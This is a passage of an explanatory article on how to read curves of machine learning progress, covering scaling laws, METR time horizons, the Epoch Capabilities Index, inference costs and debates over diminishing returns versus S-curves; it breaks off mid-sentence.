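# Is machine learning progress speeding up, steady or slowing? The evidence from performance curves

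## Curve shapes and the measures of AI progress

In machine learning, programs learn abilities from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The trained program is called a model, and the models that draw most attention today are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. They have done this for long enough to plot curves of performance against date, computing power or research effort.

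People draw opposite conclusions from these curves. Some see accelerating growth, some a steady climb, some an S-shaped curve close to its ceiling, and some gains that each take more resources than the last. Much of the disagreement comes from the axes, since the same series of models can form a straight line on one scale and flatten out or curve upwards on another.

### Families of curves

A convenient way to tell growth curves apart is to measure how long the quantity takes to double and check whether the next doubling takes longer. In the table, y is the quantity, t is time and the other letters are constants.

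| Shape | Formula | Time between doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bt | Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before |
| Logarithmic | y = b ln t | Lengthens enormously: to double y, t must rise to its own square |
| Power law | y = a·t^p | Lengthens by a constant factor, 2^(1/p) |
| Exponential | y = a·e^(ct) | Constant, at about 0.69/c |
| Hyperbolic | y = b/(T − t) | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before; y becomes infinite at date T |
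| Sigmoid | y = K/(1 + e^(−c(t − m))) | Almost constant at first, then longer; no more doublings once y reaches half the ceiling K |
| Exponential decay | y = a·e^(−ct) | Never doubles; halves every 0.69/c |

Power laws, in which y is proportional to xᵖ, are easy to misjudge. When p = 2, the curve bends upwards and each year adds more than the last, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. The curve bends downwards when p = ½, and doubling y takes four times the input. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its compute, data or size, are usually power laws.

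Exponential and hyperbolic growth both look explosive on a linear scale, but their doubling times behave differently. An exponential quantity that doubles in one year doubles again in the next. A hyperbolic quantity that doubles in one year doubles again in six months, then again in three months, so that infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No physical quantity can do that, so a hyperbolic formula can describe growth only for a limited period.

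A sigmoid, also known as an S-curve or logistic curve, starts out like an exponential and ends on a plateau. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, define its inflection point as the place where the second derivative changes sign, so that growth stops speeding up and begins to slow. In the formula above, this happens at date m, when y is half the ceiling K. The percentage growth rate, c(1 − y/K), starts to fall well before then. It has already lost a quarter of its initial value when y reaches a quarter of K.

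Error rates can decay exponentially. If a model family gets 20% of answers wrong in one year, 10% in the next and 5% in the year after, its error halves each year, but its accuracy rises from 80% to 90% to 95% and appears to level off. The negative logarithm of the error, plotted against time, is a straight line.

Logarithmic axes give equal space to equal ratios, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as that from 10 to 100, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares candidate curves for AI progress. One of its measures is already a logarithm, so an exponential curve through those points would mean a double exponential, the exponential of an exponential, on the original scale. Acceleration is a rise in the rate of progress on a given scale. A curve can accelerate on one scale and be straight on another, so a claim of acceleration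 needs to specify the scale.

### Three horizontal axes

The axis that a developer's accountant would choose is an input, such as the amount of training data or the compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations that go into a model. Suppose that performance P rises with the logarithm of compute C:

P = a + b log₁₀ C

Every tenfold increase in compute then produces the same gain, b, so returns diminish steeply. If b is ten points, the first ten-point gain, from 1 unit of compute to 10, requires nine more units, and the next requires ninety more.

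Most charts in the press have the calendar on the horizontal axis instead. Over time compute has not stood still, and if it grows exponentially, tenfold every two years for example, then log₁₀ C rises by half a unit a year. Put that into the formula:

P = a + b log₁₀ C₀ + (b/2)·t

Plotted against time, this is a straight line that rises five points a year. Diminishing returns to compute are therefore compatible with steady progress over time, and here both describe the same results. The line stays straight only while spending keeps growing. If compute began to double more slowly, the line would flatten even if the technique worked as well as before. For the line to bend upwards with the same technique, compute would have to grow faster than exponentially.

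Techniques change, which is why progress is plotted against research effort. The vertical axis shows software efficiency, the performance developers can get from a given amount of compute, and the horizontal axis shows cumulative research input, chiefly researchers' working time and the experiments they run. The steepness of the curve is called the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r = 1, doubling cumulative research input doubles efficiency, while if r = ½, doubling efficiency takes a fourfold increase in that input.

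As long as people do all the research, this is an ordinary curve of output against input. It becomes a loop once AI systems do some of the work, because better systems then add to the research effort that produces still better ones. This process is called recursive self-improvement. Some writers use the term only for the extreme case. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, for instance, defines it as an AI system that designs and develops its successor with no human intervention. By that definition, a company whose researchers stay in charge and use models as assistants has not achieved recursive self-improvement, though the loop may already have begun.

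### Percentage scores

The vertical axis is harder to choose. The simplest measure of performance is accuracy, the share of a benchmark's questions that a model answers correctly. On four-option questions, accuracy has a floor of 25%, the score from blind guessing, and a ceiling of 100%, so it cannot show whether growth is exponential, as Ge and colleagues note.

Between floor and ceiling, how a score moves depends on where the questions lie on the difficulty scale. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat a score as an average over the difficulties of the questions. In their simplest formula, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability σ(θ − b), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has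 a 50% chance of answering correctly. An advantage of 2 units raises the chance to 88%, and a deficit of 2 lowers it to 12%.

A benchmark therefore registers a gain in ability only if it has questions near the level at which the model improves. The essay *a benchmark is a sensor* describes a tradeoff for a designer writing a thousand questions. If they are all about equally difficult, the score responds to small changes in ability within a narrow band but barely responds outside it. Varying the difficulty widens the band but leaves few questions at each level, which makes the results noisy.

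Benchmarks also become too easy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimates that they are useful for one to three years before the leading models get nearly everything right. Even during that time, a model can score very differently on two tests. In Epoch's data, GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, scores 78% on a mock paper for an American school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a collection of far harder problems.

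### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, wanted a measure that would outlast any one benchmark, so it graded tasks by how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing financial trades takes eight hours. The researchers had to combine three collections of tasks to get this range because, according to *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, nobody had built a single benchmark both easy enough for GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic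 in 2025.

Skilled professionals then worked through most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length t of each task. For the rest the researchers used estimates. Each model attempted each task about eight times. Finally the researchers fitted a logistic curve to every model's successes and failures:

p(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

For each model, the fit estimates β, which sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h, the time horizon. When a task's length t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve predicts 80% success, and it equals h divided by 4^(1/β). Kwa and colleagues found it to be four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. METR uses a model's release date only afterwards, to plot the horizons over time. The original paper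 found horizons doubling roughly every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its current figures, lists common misreadings of the term "time horizon". A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours, not to how long a model can work unattended. AI agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than humans do. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, rather than an engineer who knows the code. A 50% success rate also does not mean that the model has an even chance on every task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The scale has no upper limit, but long tasks are in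 limited supply, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current task set.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index or ECI, dispenses with human working time and infers difficulty from the models' own results. The method is item response theory, which psychologists use to compare candidates who have sat different examinations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the version behind the index:

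score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D))

C is the ability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is a slope that sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Nobody observes these quantities directly, which is why psychologists call such an ability latent. A computer searches for the values that together best reproduce the recorded scores. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This works because different models' sets of benchmarks overlap. If an old model and a middling one have both taken an easy test, and the middling one and a new one have both taken a hard test, then the old and new models can be compared although they have no test in common. The calculation uses no data on dates or compute.

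Since the formula uses only the difference between C and D, adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty changes nothing, and neither does stretching the scale if the slopes are adjusted to match. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5's score is about 15% higher, but this doesn't mean it is 15% more capable. Changes in the index's rate of increase are meaningful, so a rise from ten points a year to twenty would indicate faster progress. The index has no maximum. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, which also covers its unreleased models.

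Despite their different looks, the two measures are close relatives. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe METR's method as item response theory anchored to an external scale, human time. The ECI has no such anchor, which allows it to combine many benchmarks but leaves its numbers harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues worked out a conversion for models that had both kinds of measurement:

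time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The result is in minutes, and the formula accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. It gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4, which has an ability of 1.60 on the paper's original scale, and about three hours for GPT-5, which has an ability of 2.65. Nguyen and Fithian also give 4 minutes for GPT-4, while METR's own figure for GPT-5 is somewhat below three hours. The position of C in the exponent matters more than the exact fit, because it means that adding a fixed amount to ability multiplies the horizon by a fixed factor. An increase of about 0.19 units is enough to double the horizon. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it put the equivalent increase on the published index at roughly five points.

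### One series of models, three curves

An invented example shows how this affects a graph. Four models appear a year apart, with abilities of −2, 0, 2 and 4. One test has a difficulty of 0 and a harder one has a difficulty of 4, both with a slope of 1. For simplicity, the time horizon in hours is e to the power of ability.

| Year | Ability | Score on the test | Score on the harder test | Time horizon |
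|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | 0.2% | 0.14 hours |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 2% | 1 hour |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 12% | 7.4 hours |
| 3 | 4 | 98% | 50% | 55 hours |

Ability rises in a straight line, by two units a year. Scores on the first test rise by 38 points, then 38, then 10, following a sigmoid that is levelling off. The time horizon grows more than sevenfold each year, doubling about every four months, so it gains less than one hour in the first year and about 47 hours in the last. Progress therefore looks steady in ability, nearly finished on the first test and explosive in the time horizon, though every figure is correct. On the harder test, scores rise by about 2, 10 and 38 points, which looks like a take-off.

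Now let a fifth model arrive in year 4. If its ability is 6, the old pace continues, and its score on the first test is 99.8%. If its ability is 8, the pace has doubled, and the score is 99.97%. On a test so close to its ceiling, hardly anyone would notice. The horizons would be about 400 hours in one case and 3,000 in the other, and on a logarithmic axis the second would stand visibly above the line through the earlier points. (This supposes that someone had tasks long enough to measure it.)

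The example assumes that equal steps in the ability column represent equal gains in ability, which is disputable. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* agrees that the ECI and time-horizon graphs are essentially the same picture with a transformed axis, but argues that neither gives the real size of a step, because the spacing on the ability scale comes from the choice of the logistic function.

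### Four views

There are four competing accounts of the actual record, and they are not all about the same plot. The first is that each gain takes more compute, data or research effort than the last, so performance plotted against these inputs shows diminishing returns, and performance keeps rising over time because the inputs keep growing. The second is that progress over time follows an S-curve, and that the time horizon plotted against release date is near or past its inflection point. The third is that ability grows at a steady rate over time, with occasional new methods raising the level or the slope. The fourth is that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which bends the curve of ability against time upwards as AI systems take over more of the research.

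## The view that each gain costs more than the last

Those who see diminishing returns plot performance against the resources developers put in. The best-documented of these curves comes from training language models. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 1.5 to about 22%.

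### The scaling law and its exponent

Loss falls as developers spend more compute on training. The usual formula is:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

C is compute and A is a constant. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss, and the exponent α sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. Plotting the logarithm of L − E against the logarithm of C gives a straight line with slope −α. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, adds that the slope differs between experimental set-ups, so the law describes particular set-ups and is not a universal theorem.

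Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted the law without a floor in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and put α at about 0.054. Each halving of the reducible loss multiplies the compute required by 2^(1/α). With α rounded to 0.05, that is 2²⁰, or about a million. If compute grows fivefold a year, each halving takes 8.6 years. Ten times the compute removes only 11% of the reducible loss.

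In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. Under this definition, the law implies that compute has to grow as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the 13th, and the amount of data as the 11th. Computer scientists seldom meet powers above 3 in problems they regard as tractable. Ord also points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the model before. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that developers had already halved the loss once, that halving it again would take another million-fold increase in compute, and that at the halving after that "probably it's game over".

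The factor of a million depends on leaving out the floor, however. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) includes a survey of published exponents, and nearly all the studies in it arrive at about 0.05 when they fit a power law with no E. Fits that include E give larger exponents, which apply only to the reducible part. The best known is the Chinchilla law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. It separates the number of parameters, N, from the number of training tokens, D:

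L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) puts both of Hoffmann's exponents at around 0.3, against 0.048 for Kaplan. The figures are not directly comparable, because Hoffmann's apply to model size and data and Kaplan's to compute. Training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data. If both of Hoffmann's exponents are 0.3, the best policy is to increase size and data each as the square root of compute. The reducible loss then falls with compute with an exponent of 0.15, so halving it takes about a hundred times the compute.

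Estimates that halving the loss takes a hundred or a million times more compute can both fit the same models, because the smaller one counts only the loss above a floor. In an illustrative case, the loss is 2.6, of which 1.7 is the floor, E. A hundredfold increase in compute halves the reducible 0.9 and brings the loss to 2.15. A power law with no floor and an exponent of 0.05 predicts 2.07, which is hard to tell apart from 2.15 in noisy data. After another hundredfold increase, the predictions are 1.93 with the floor and 1.64 without it, and 1.64 is below the supposed floor. The fit with a floor therefore implies that the next halving takes much less compute, but only the reducible loss is halved, and the total loss can never fall below E. Ord notices that the Chinchilla loss curve bends away from a straight line on logarithmic axes and concludes that returns are even worse than a power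 law. A floor would produce that bend even if the reducible part followed an exact power law.

Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the advice on how to allocate compute. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that N grow as C^0.71, which leaves much less for data. They had also noticed that, far beyond the sizes they tested, their law for compute contradicted their law for data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) derives how much compute a developer saves by switching from Kaplan's allocation to Hoffmann's. For very large training runs, the saving follows a power law in compute. Better allocation can therefore replace some of the extra compute a developer would otherwise need.

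The exact formula is still unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) raises the sum of Chinchilla's size and data terms to an additional power, k, so Chinchilla is the special case k = 1. The best ratio of data to parameters under the new law moves further from Chinchilla's as models grow, and the two differ by a factor of 100 at the scale of today's largest models. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models*, the Kaplan and Hoffmann laws have similar slopes between about 10¹⁹ and 10²² operations but diverge strongly outside that range. Ord's figure for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, far above that range.

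The evidence that the curves follow a power law is stronger than the evidence for any particular exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compares power laws with exponential decay and finds that, for loss against data, the best power laws have 50 to 100 times less squared error. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code by fitting a power law with a floor to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. The exponent for data may be explained by the statistics of language. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calculates it from two measurable properties of text: how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context lengthens, and how fast correlations between tokens fade with distance. The calculated exponent matches the observed curves without further fitting. If this holds generally, gains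 from extra data are slow because of language itself, and better engineering of the same kind of model will not change that.

### Hanson's lognormal argument

Robin Hanson, an economist, has a different reason to doubt that exponential inputs produce exponential results. In *Lognormal Jobs* he supposes that each kind of job needs a certain level of computing power before a computer can replace the person who does it, and that these levels follow a lognormal distribution. This means that their logarithms form a bell curve, and exponentially growing computing power moves through it at constant speed. Hanson's vertical axis is the share of jobs that computers have taken over, and his horizontal axis is time:

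share = Φ((log C₀ + g·t − μ)/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, g is the yearly growth in the logarithm of computing power, and μ and σ are the centre and spread of the bell curve. Suppose that σ is five powers of ten and that computing power rises tenfold every two years. At the centre of the curve, the share of jobs done by computers rises by 4 percentage points a year. Ten years before or after that, it rises by 2.4 points a year, and twenty years before or after, by 0.5 points. Progress can therefore fairly be called steady during the middle decade or two, although the total share follows an S-shaped curve over the whole period.

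If the spread (σ) were one power of ten instead of five, computers would take over 20% of jobs a year at the peak, and the change would feel like a flood. Hanson allows for bursts and lulls in displacement where jobs clump together. A commenter under the post expected a clump at the difficult end, because people can often make a job more useful by making it harder. One reply was that real jobs differ widely in their requirements and that there is no clear reason for many to sit at the borderline. Hanson gives no measurements of the distribution, but offers as evidence that a relatively steady rate of displacement is "roughly what we do see".

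The argument is about a pool of tasks, so it is compatible with any growth in ability, including an exponentially growing time horizon. Brian Chau's essay *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* quotes Hanson making the same point about hardware and software together and uses it to argue against forecasts of runaway self-improvement.

### The cost of running a model

Developers pay to train a model once, but they pay for inference, the running of the finished model, every time someone uses it. Many recent models produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, and their performance improves when they can reason for longer. A note on measures of ability by METR (2026) describes power laws and log-linear returns as two common relations between score and spending. With log-linear returns, each tenfold increase in spending adds the same number of points.

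OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, show accuracy on a school mathematics competition rising linearly with the logarithm of compute. One chart varies the compute used for inference, and the other varies the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raises accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase for reinforcement learning raises it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. Ord infers that reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more compute to raise accuracy from 20% to 80%. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he argues that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to use longer chains of thought, so the gains require more spending on inference.

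Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but not the figure of 10,000. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, which contain few points, and the slope depends on the algorithm. In one much smaller-scale comparison, a newer reinforcement learning method had more than twice the slope of an established one. The estimate is best read as describing two early models.

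Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) applies the question to time horizons, using a METR chart that plots them against spending per task. Human professionals follow a nearly straight line on the chart, at about $120 an hour, while the curves for AI agents rise and then flatten. Ord divides the cost of a task by the time it would take a human to get an hourly rate for the agent. At their cheapest points, the agents range from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3, but they become much more expensive near their limits. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long costs about 25 times as much, $240 instead of $10. The rate for o3 reaches $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half, half of which it fails.

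Agents with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, even at their cheapest points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that part of METR's trend comes from spending that cannot keep rising. His sample is small, he plots cost against horizon rather than release date, and he suspects that METR overestimated the prices of the OpenAI models.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the cost of reaching a given benchmark score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplies the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks, as recorded by Epoch AI, by the lowest price on offer. The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, which tests knowledge and reasoning, and 11.7 on a mathematics test, or roughly five to ten times a year overall. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, from 2.4 to 11.5 for GPQA-Diamond and from 5.3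 to 25.9 for mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, the estimate of 4.7 rests on 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that the cost did not fall.

Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. This cost can rise even as inference gets cheaper. If the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

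Gundlach and colleagues then estimated how much of the progress came from higher spending. They measured scores in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which has no ceiling. Among models that offered the best score for their price, GPQA-Diamond log-odds rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 when the researchers held the cost of running the benchmark constant. Controlling for cost made less difference in mathematics, where the yearly gain fell from 2.6 to 2.2, and in software repair, where it fell from 1.1 to 0.89. It made no difference among the models that set GPQA-Diamond records, but there were only seven of them, too few to support a firm conclusion. Rising spending therefore explains a large part of the progress on GPQA-Diamond among the best-value models, and less in the other comparisons.

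The falling price of existing abilities may matter more economically than the rising price of new ones. Epoch AI objects that Ord compared only models that were state of the art at release, and so missed how quickly the same ability becomes cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at a low reasoning setting, and the cost had fallen by about two thirds. By this account, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it could cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that very small models may never gain broad abilities, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of cheap models trained to imitate larger ones.

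OpenAI argues that better models bring in the money for the next round of compute, and it has published charts in which its compute and revenue both roughly triple each year. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord replies that the causation more likely runs the other way, with revenue determining how much compute the company can afford. The monetary value of a one-point gain in accuracy isn't fixed, however, and Ord accepts that financial returns could grow much faster than measured quality.

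### Small errors and long tasks

That gap between measured quality and usefulness is the basis of the main reply to the diminishing-returns view. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task made up of many steps. If a model performs each step correctly with probability p, the steps are independent and any mistake is fatal, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to a success rate s gives the longest task the model can manage at that rate:

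H = ln s / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that length rises to about 693 steps. The gain of 0.9 percentage points would hardly show on a chart of accuracy, but the model can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. When errors are rare, the task length a model has an even chance of completing is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

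Compounding alone does not overcome the diminishing returns in the scaling law, though. If errors per step fell in proportion to the loss, doubling the length of tasks a model can complete would still take a million times the compute at α = 0.05. Ord cites Epoch AI's estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Over seven months, the doubling time in METR's original trend, effective compute grows by a factor of 4.3, enough to lower the loss by about 7%. But the error rate per step has to halve for task length to double in that time. Either a small fall in loss removes a disproportionate share of the errors that matter, or most of the improvement comes from later training and longer reasoning.

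Sinha and colleagues tested how errors compound in a task that needs hardly any intelligence. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model had all the knowledge and the full plan it needed, so failures came from execution. All but the two smallest Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first step right almost every time. Larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones, with no sign of diminishing returns, although each family had at most four sizes. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

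That result is already evidence against a constant error rate. With a constant rate, a model would fall to 50% by turn 15 if its accuracy were about 95.5% per turn, but Qwen3-32B began close to 100%. To find out why accuracy dropped, Sinha and colleagues inserted a chosen share of wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and larger models were no less prone to it. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

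In a final experiment, the researchers measured how many numbers each model could add up in a single turn with 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were constant and independent, GPT-5's accuracy per step would be 99.99% and Gemini's 99.81%, so a gap of less than a fifth of a percentage point would produce an eighteenfold difference in length. Without written reasoning, models as large as DeepSeek-V3 could not get beyond six steps. Sinha and colleagues caution that success on such an artificial task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, and that their measure does not account for models correcting their own mistakes.

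METR's results depart from a constant failure rate in the opposite direction. If models failed at a constant rate per minute of human working time, the 80% horizon would be about 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon, but METR found it to be four to six times shorter. Success therefore falls quickly on fairly short tasks and more slowly on long ones. Ord, who had proposed the constant rate for METR's data, now accepts Gus Hamilton's analysis, in which the failure rate declines as tasks get longer. The change matters most when high reliability is needed, since Hamilton's estimates of the 99% horizon differ from METR's by a factor of about 20.

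GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many tasks near its horizon are even harder to reconcile with independent slips. If the failure rate were constant, the model should succeed on all eight attempts in only a few per cent of cases and fail on all eight equally rarely, but each happens in a third of cases. Many failures evidently come from tasks that the model cannot do at all, and making fewer errors on steps it already performs well will not enable it to do them. The compounding argument correctly shows that accuracy per step understates progress in task length, but it does not fully explain why real time horizons have grown.

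### From returns to a rate over time

The small exponent determines how much effective compute a gain requires, and how long the gain takes depends on how quickly developers obtain that compute. The table shows the time it takes to halve the reducible loss at several rates of growth in effective compute. The twelvefold rate combines Epoch AI's estimates for compute and algorithms.

| Exponent α | Increase needed | Years at fourfold growth | Years at fivefold growth | Years at twelvefold growth |
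|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000,000 times | 10 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 times | 5 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.15 | 100 times | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

If growth continues at the same rate, the next halving in every cell takes as long as the last. Ord objects that better algorithms change only the constant in front of the scaling law and leave its exponent just as poor. That is true, but improving the constant threefold every year has the same effect as tripling compute every year, and it costs far less.

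Algorithmic progress lowers the spending needed for a halving. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that hardware of a given performance becomes 30% cheaper each year. At that rate, fourfold annual growth in compute raises spending on the largest training run 2.8-fold a year. With an exponent of 0.05 and no algorithmic progress, a halving would take ten years, and the cost of the largest run would rise from $100 million to about $3 trillion. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the halving would take 5.6 years and the final run would cost about $31 billion.

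A forecast of slower progress therefore has to assume both diminishing returns and slower growth in spending or efficiency than before. Ord argues for the second assumption. He thinks that adding compute is becoming less effective in the first stage of training, where good text is running short, and that the same will soon happen in reinforcement learning and inference. In February 2026 he expected a slight slowdown that year and an appreciable one from 2027, though he allowed that some new way of using compute might take over. Diminishing returns alone would not support his forecast, because the exponent was just as small in the years when progress was fast.

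## The view that progress follows an S-curve near its turning point

A slowdown like the one Ord expects would make the plot of time horizon against release date an S-curve. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the curve had already passed its inflection point. METR had fitted an exponential to its measurements and concluded that an S-curve fitted to them would have its inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to newer data and estimated the inflection point at 6 June 2025.

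In the abstract, they argue that METR's data do not support exponential growth, even over short periods. Later they are more cautious, writing that data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or an S-curve and that continued exponential improvement is plausible. They say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

### One S-curve for the whole record

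METR's data covered 28 models and labelled 15 of them state of the art at release. Ge and colleagues kept those 15, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. They took each model's 50% time horizon h and release date d, and fitted this curve:

h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

The ceiling is γ, δ₁ sets how steeply the curve climbs, and δ₂ shifts it earlier or later. A computer adjusted all three to minimize the average squared gap between the curve and the measured horizons. The curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point.

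On this curve, models from OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) onwards fall on the nearly straight middle section, where each month adds about the same number of minutes.

The paper gives no figure for the ceiling, but it can be estimated from METR's horizons on either side of the inflection point, 6 June 2025. OpenAI's o3, released seven weeks before that date, had a horizon of 92 minutes, and GPT-5, released nine weeks after it, had a horizon of 137 minutes. A logistic curve through both points with its inflection on that date levels off at about 225 minutes, or three and three quarter hours. The paper's curve need not pass exactly through either point, so its ceiling could be anywhere from three to four and a half hours.

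The same reconstructed curve fits the recent models at the expense of accuracy on earlier ones. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, it gives a horizon of about 40 seconds, while METR's estimate is about 4 minutes. The curve is too low by a factor of six, but the gap is less than three and a half minutes, so it adds little to an average of squared errors in minutes.

### What the fitting errors can show

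Ge and colleagues compared five curves by their mean squared error. Taking the square root gives a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | What the fit tried to match | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | Horizons in minutes | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | Success or failure on tasks | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
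| Two-part model with splines (flexible curves) | Success or failure on tasks | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | Success or failure on tasks | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid's error is one-twelfth that of METR's exponential. But the sigmoid was the only curve fitted by minimising the error measure in the table, and Ge and colleagues themselves say the comparison is not fair. The sigmoid also has three adjustable parameters to the exponential's two, and every curve was scored on the same models used to fit it.

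Measuring error in squared minutes gives the newest models nearly all the weight. A 10% error on a 160-minute horizon is 16 minutes, which adds 256 to the sum of squares, while a 10% error on a 4-minute horizon adds only 0.16. METR fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10% error counts the same at any length, and the line accounted for 98% of the variation. Both methods are legitimate, but METR's finds the curve that best describes seven years of proportional growth, while the sigmoid fit mostly finds the curve that best describes the last few models.

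The errors in the table can't be used to rank the shapes, because they also depend heavily on the fitting method. The two-part model with exponentials, in the bottom row, could reproduce METR's curve almost exactly if the fit set the contribution of reasoning close to zero. Its error is still eight times as large as that curve's, because it was fitted to a different target.

The horizons themselves are also not known to within a few minutes. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limits, estimates that its margin of error has historically been about a factor of two in each direction. The errors are partly correlated across models, so comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable. Still, a measured horizon of 137 minutes could reflect a true value of 70 or 270, so a curve that typically misses the measurements by 5 minutes is not much better supported than one that misses by 18.

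### Base capability multiplied by reasoning

Because a good fit could not settle the matter, Ge and colleagues added a theory of why growth had looked exponential. They divide a model's capability into two parts. Base capability comes from the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and from later training unrelated to reasoning. Reasoning capability comes from training a model to reason before it answers. The horizon is then:

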